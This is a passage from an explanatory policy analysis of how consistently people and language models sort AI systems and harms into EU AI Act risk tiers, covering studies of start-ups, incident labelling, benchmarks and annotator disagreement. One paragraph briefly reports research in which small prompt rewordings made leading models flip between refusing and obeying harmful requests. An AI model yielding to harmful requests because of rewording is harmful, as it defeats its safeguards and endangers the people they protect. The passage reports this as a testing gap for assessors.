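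The team also compared its measure with an older one, the Criticality Index. On ranked data, each is a linear transformation of the other, so their agreement isn't independent support. Incident records can't show the severity of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Both methods rank harms rather than AI systems. Competitive dynamics, for instance, are a feature of an industry, and discrimination can come from a recruitment tool or a chatbot. To compare systems using either ranking, an assessor would still have to estimate how much each system contributes to each harm.

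### Do people put the same system in the same tier?

The AI Act's tiers apply directly to systems, so they are a better test of agreement. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI used drafts of the Act to classify 106 AI systems for business functions such as marketing and accounting. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk. Many of the unclear cases depended on undefined terms. For example, it was uncertain whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is a "safety component".

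*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applies the final Act to 628 German start-ups. Five language models classified each use of AI by majority vote, working from public descriptions. Two human reviewers then checked every label and discussed any that either of them rejected. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups. The models' label matched the final one for 501 of the other 559, or 89.6 per cent.

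Some of these matches could be luck. If the models and reviewers had assigned the three tiers at random, in the proportions they actually used, they would have agreed 34.6 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.896 − 0.346) ÷ (1 − 0.346) ≈ 0.84

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The result of 0.84 is high, but the reviewers were checking the models' answers, which may have influenced their own. The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other before their discussions. The models' errors were mostly overestimates of risk. They rated 197 start-ups as high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower tier.

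*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a better design, though it covers incidents rather than systems. Three or four people labelled a shuffled sample without seeing a language model's answers. The researchers then compared how closely the model agreed with each person to how closely the people agreed with one another. If two experts often disagree, a model that disagrees with one of them may be no worse than the other expert.

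Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how staff at one large company classified their own systems. The 78 employees used a web tool that turned the Act into a series of questions. The researchers watched the first 11, and the other 67 worked alone. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the one about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment.

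Some of the observed employees misclassified their systems because they considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. Each employee classified a system from their own work, so the study explains why grades might differ but doesn't measure how often they do.

Language models also struggle with some of the Act's categories. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had one model write 339 scenarios for four tiers and a smaller one classify them. The F1 score combines how many of a tier's cases the classifier finds with how many of its choices for that tier are right, and 1 is perfect:

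| Tier | F1 score | Share of the tier's cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 89% |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 88% |
| Limited risk | 0.65 | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 29% |

Davvetas and colleagues blame the Act for not defining the two lower tiers clearly, but their own definitions may be part of the problem. They based the limited-risk tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Legal experts did not validate the answers treated as correct, which came from the instructions given to the first model, so the scores don't show how well the classifier's answers would match a court's.

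Assessors who rate harms numerically can also agree on which harms are worse but not on how bad each one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts that could lead language models to harm disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, and agreement on several aspects of severity was only 0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. If a strict tier began at 3, the harshest and most lenient annotators would often put the same prompt in different tiers. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability.

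### Facts, criteria and values

These disagreements need different remedies. A regulator can find the source of a disagreement by first giving the assessors the missing facts and then a precise rule. If they still disagree about what the rule should be, the dispute is about values.

| Disputed case | Source of the disagreement | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that monitors batteries and may perform a safety function | Missing facts about how customers use it | The provider and its customers |
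| Whether maintenance software is a "safety component" | Vague criteria | The Commission through guidance, and finally the courts |
| Whether permanent authoritarian rule is as bad as a million deaths | Values | An elected legislature, for legal purposes |

The appliedAI Institute for Europe couldn't classify some start-ups, often because facts were missing. A shift-planning tool, for example, might be low-risk if it uses only expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Even testing a language model leaves gaps. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Two assessors applying the same rule could therefore get different results unless they tested many wordings.

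Assessors who seem to disagree about legal criteria may be disagreeing about values. In *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts reviewed the risk labels for a range of AI uses. One wanted a lower tier for software that identifies suspects in video footage because the police need such evidence. That expert was counting the software's benefit against its risk. Even with a clearer definition of "suspect", the experts would still have to decide whether benefits should affect the tier.

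The annotators probably rated severity differently for more than one reason. Shared examples of a 2 and a 4 might bring their ratings closer together. But if a disabled annotator rates an insult as more severe because of the harm such insults have done, training that person to give a lower score would hide a real disagreement.

In Levy and Perl's certification method, choosing the acceptable failure rate is a value judgement, while testing a system against it is a matter of fact, so critics can challenge either one separately. The same separation would help a broader scale, but better agreement among assessors wouldn't prove that its ranking was right. If a law rated every hiring tool as riskier than every protein-design tool, assessors could agree perfectly when applying it without ever comparing the harms.
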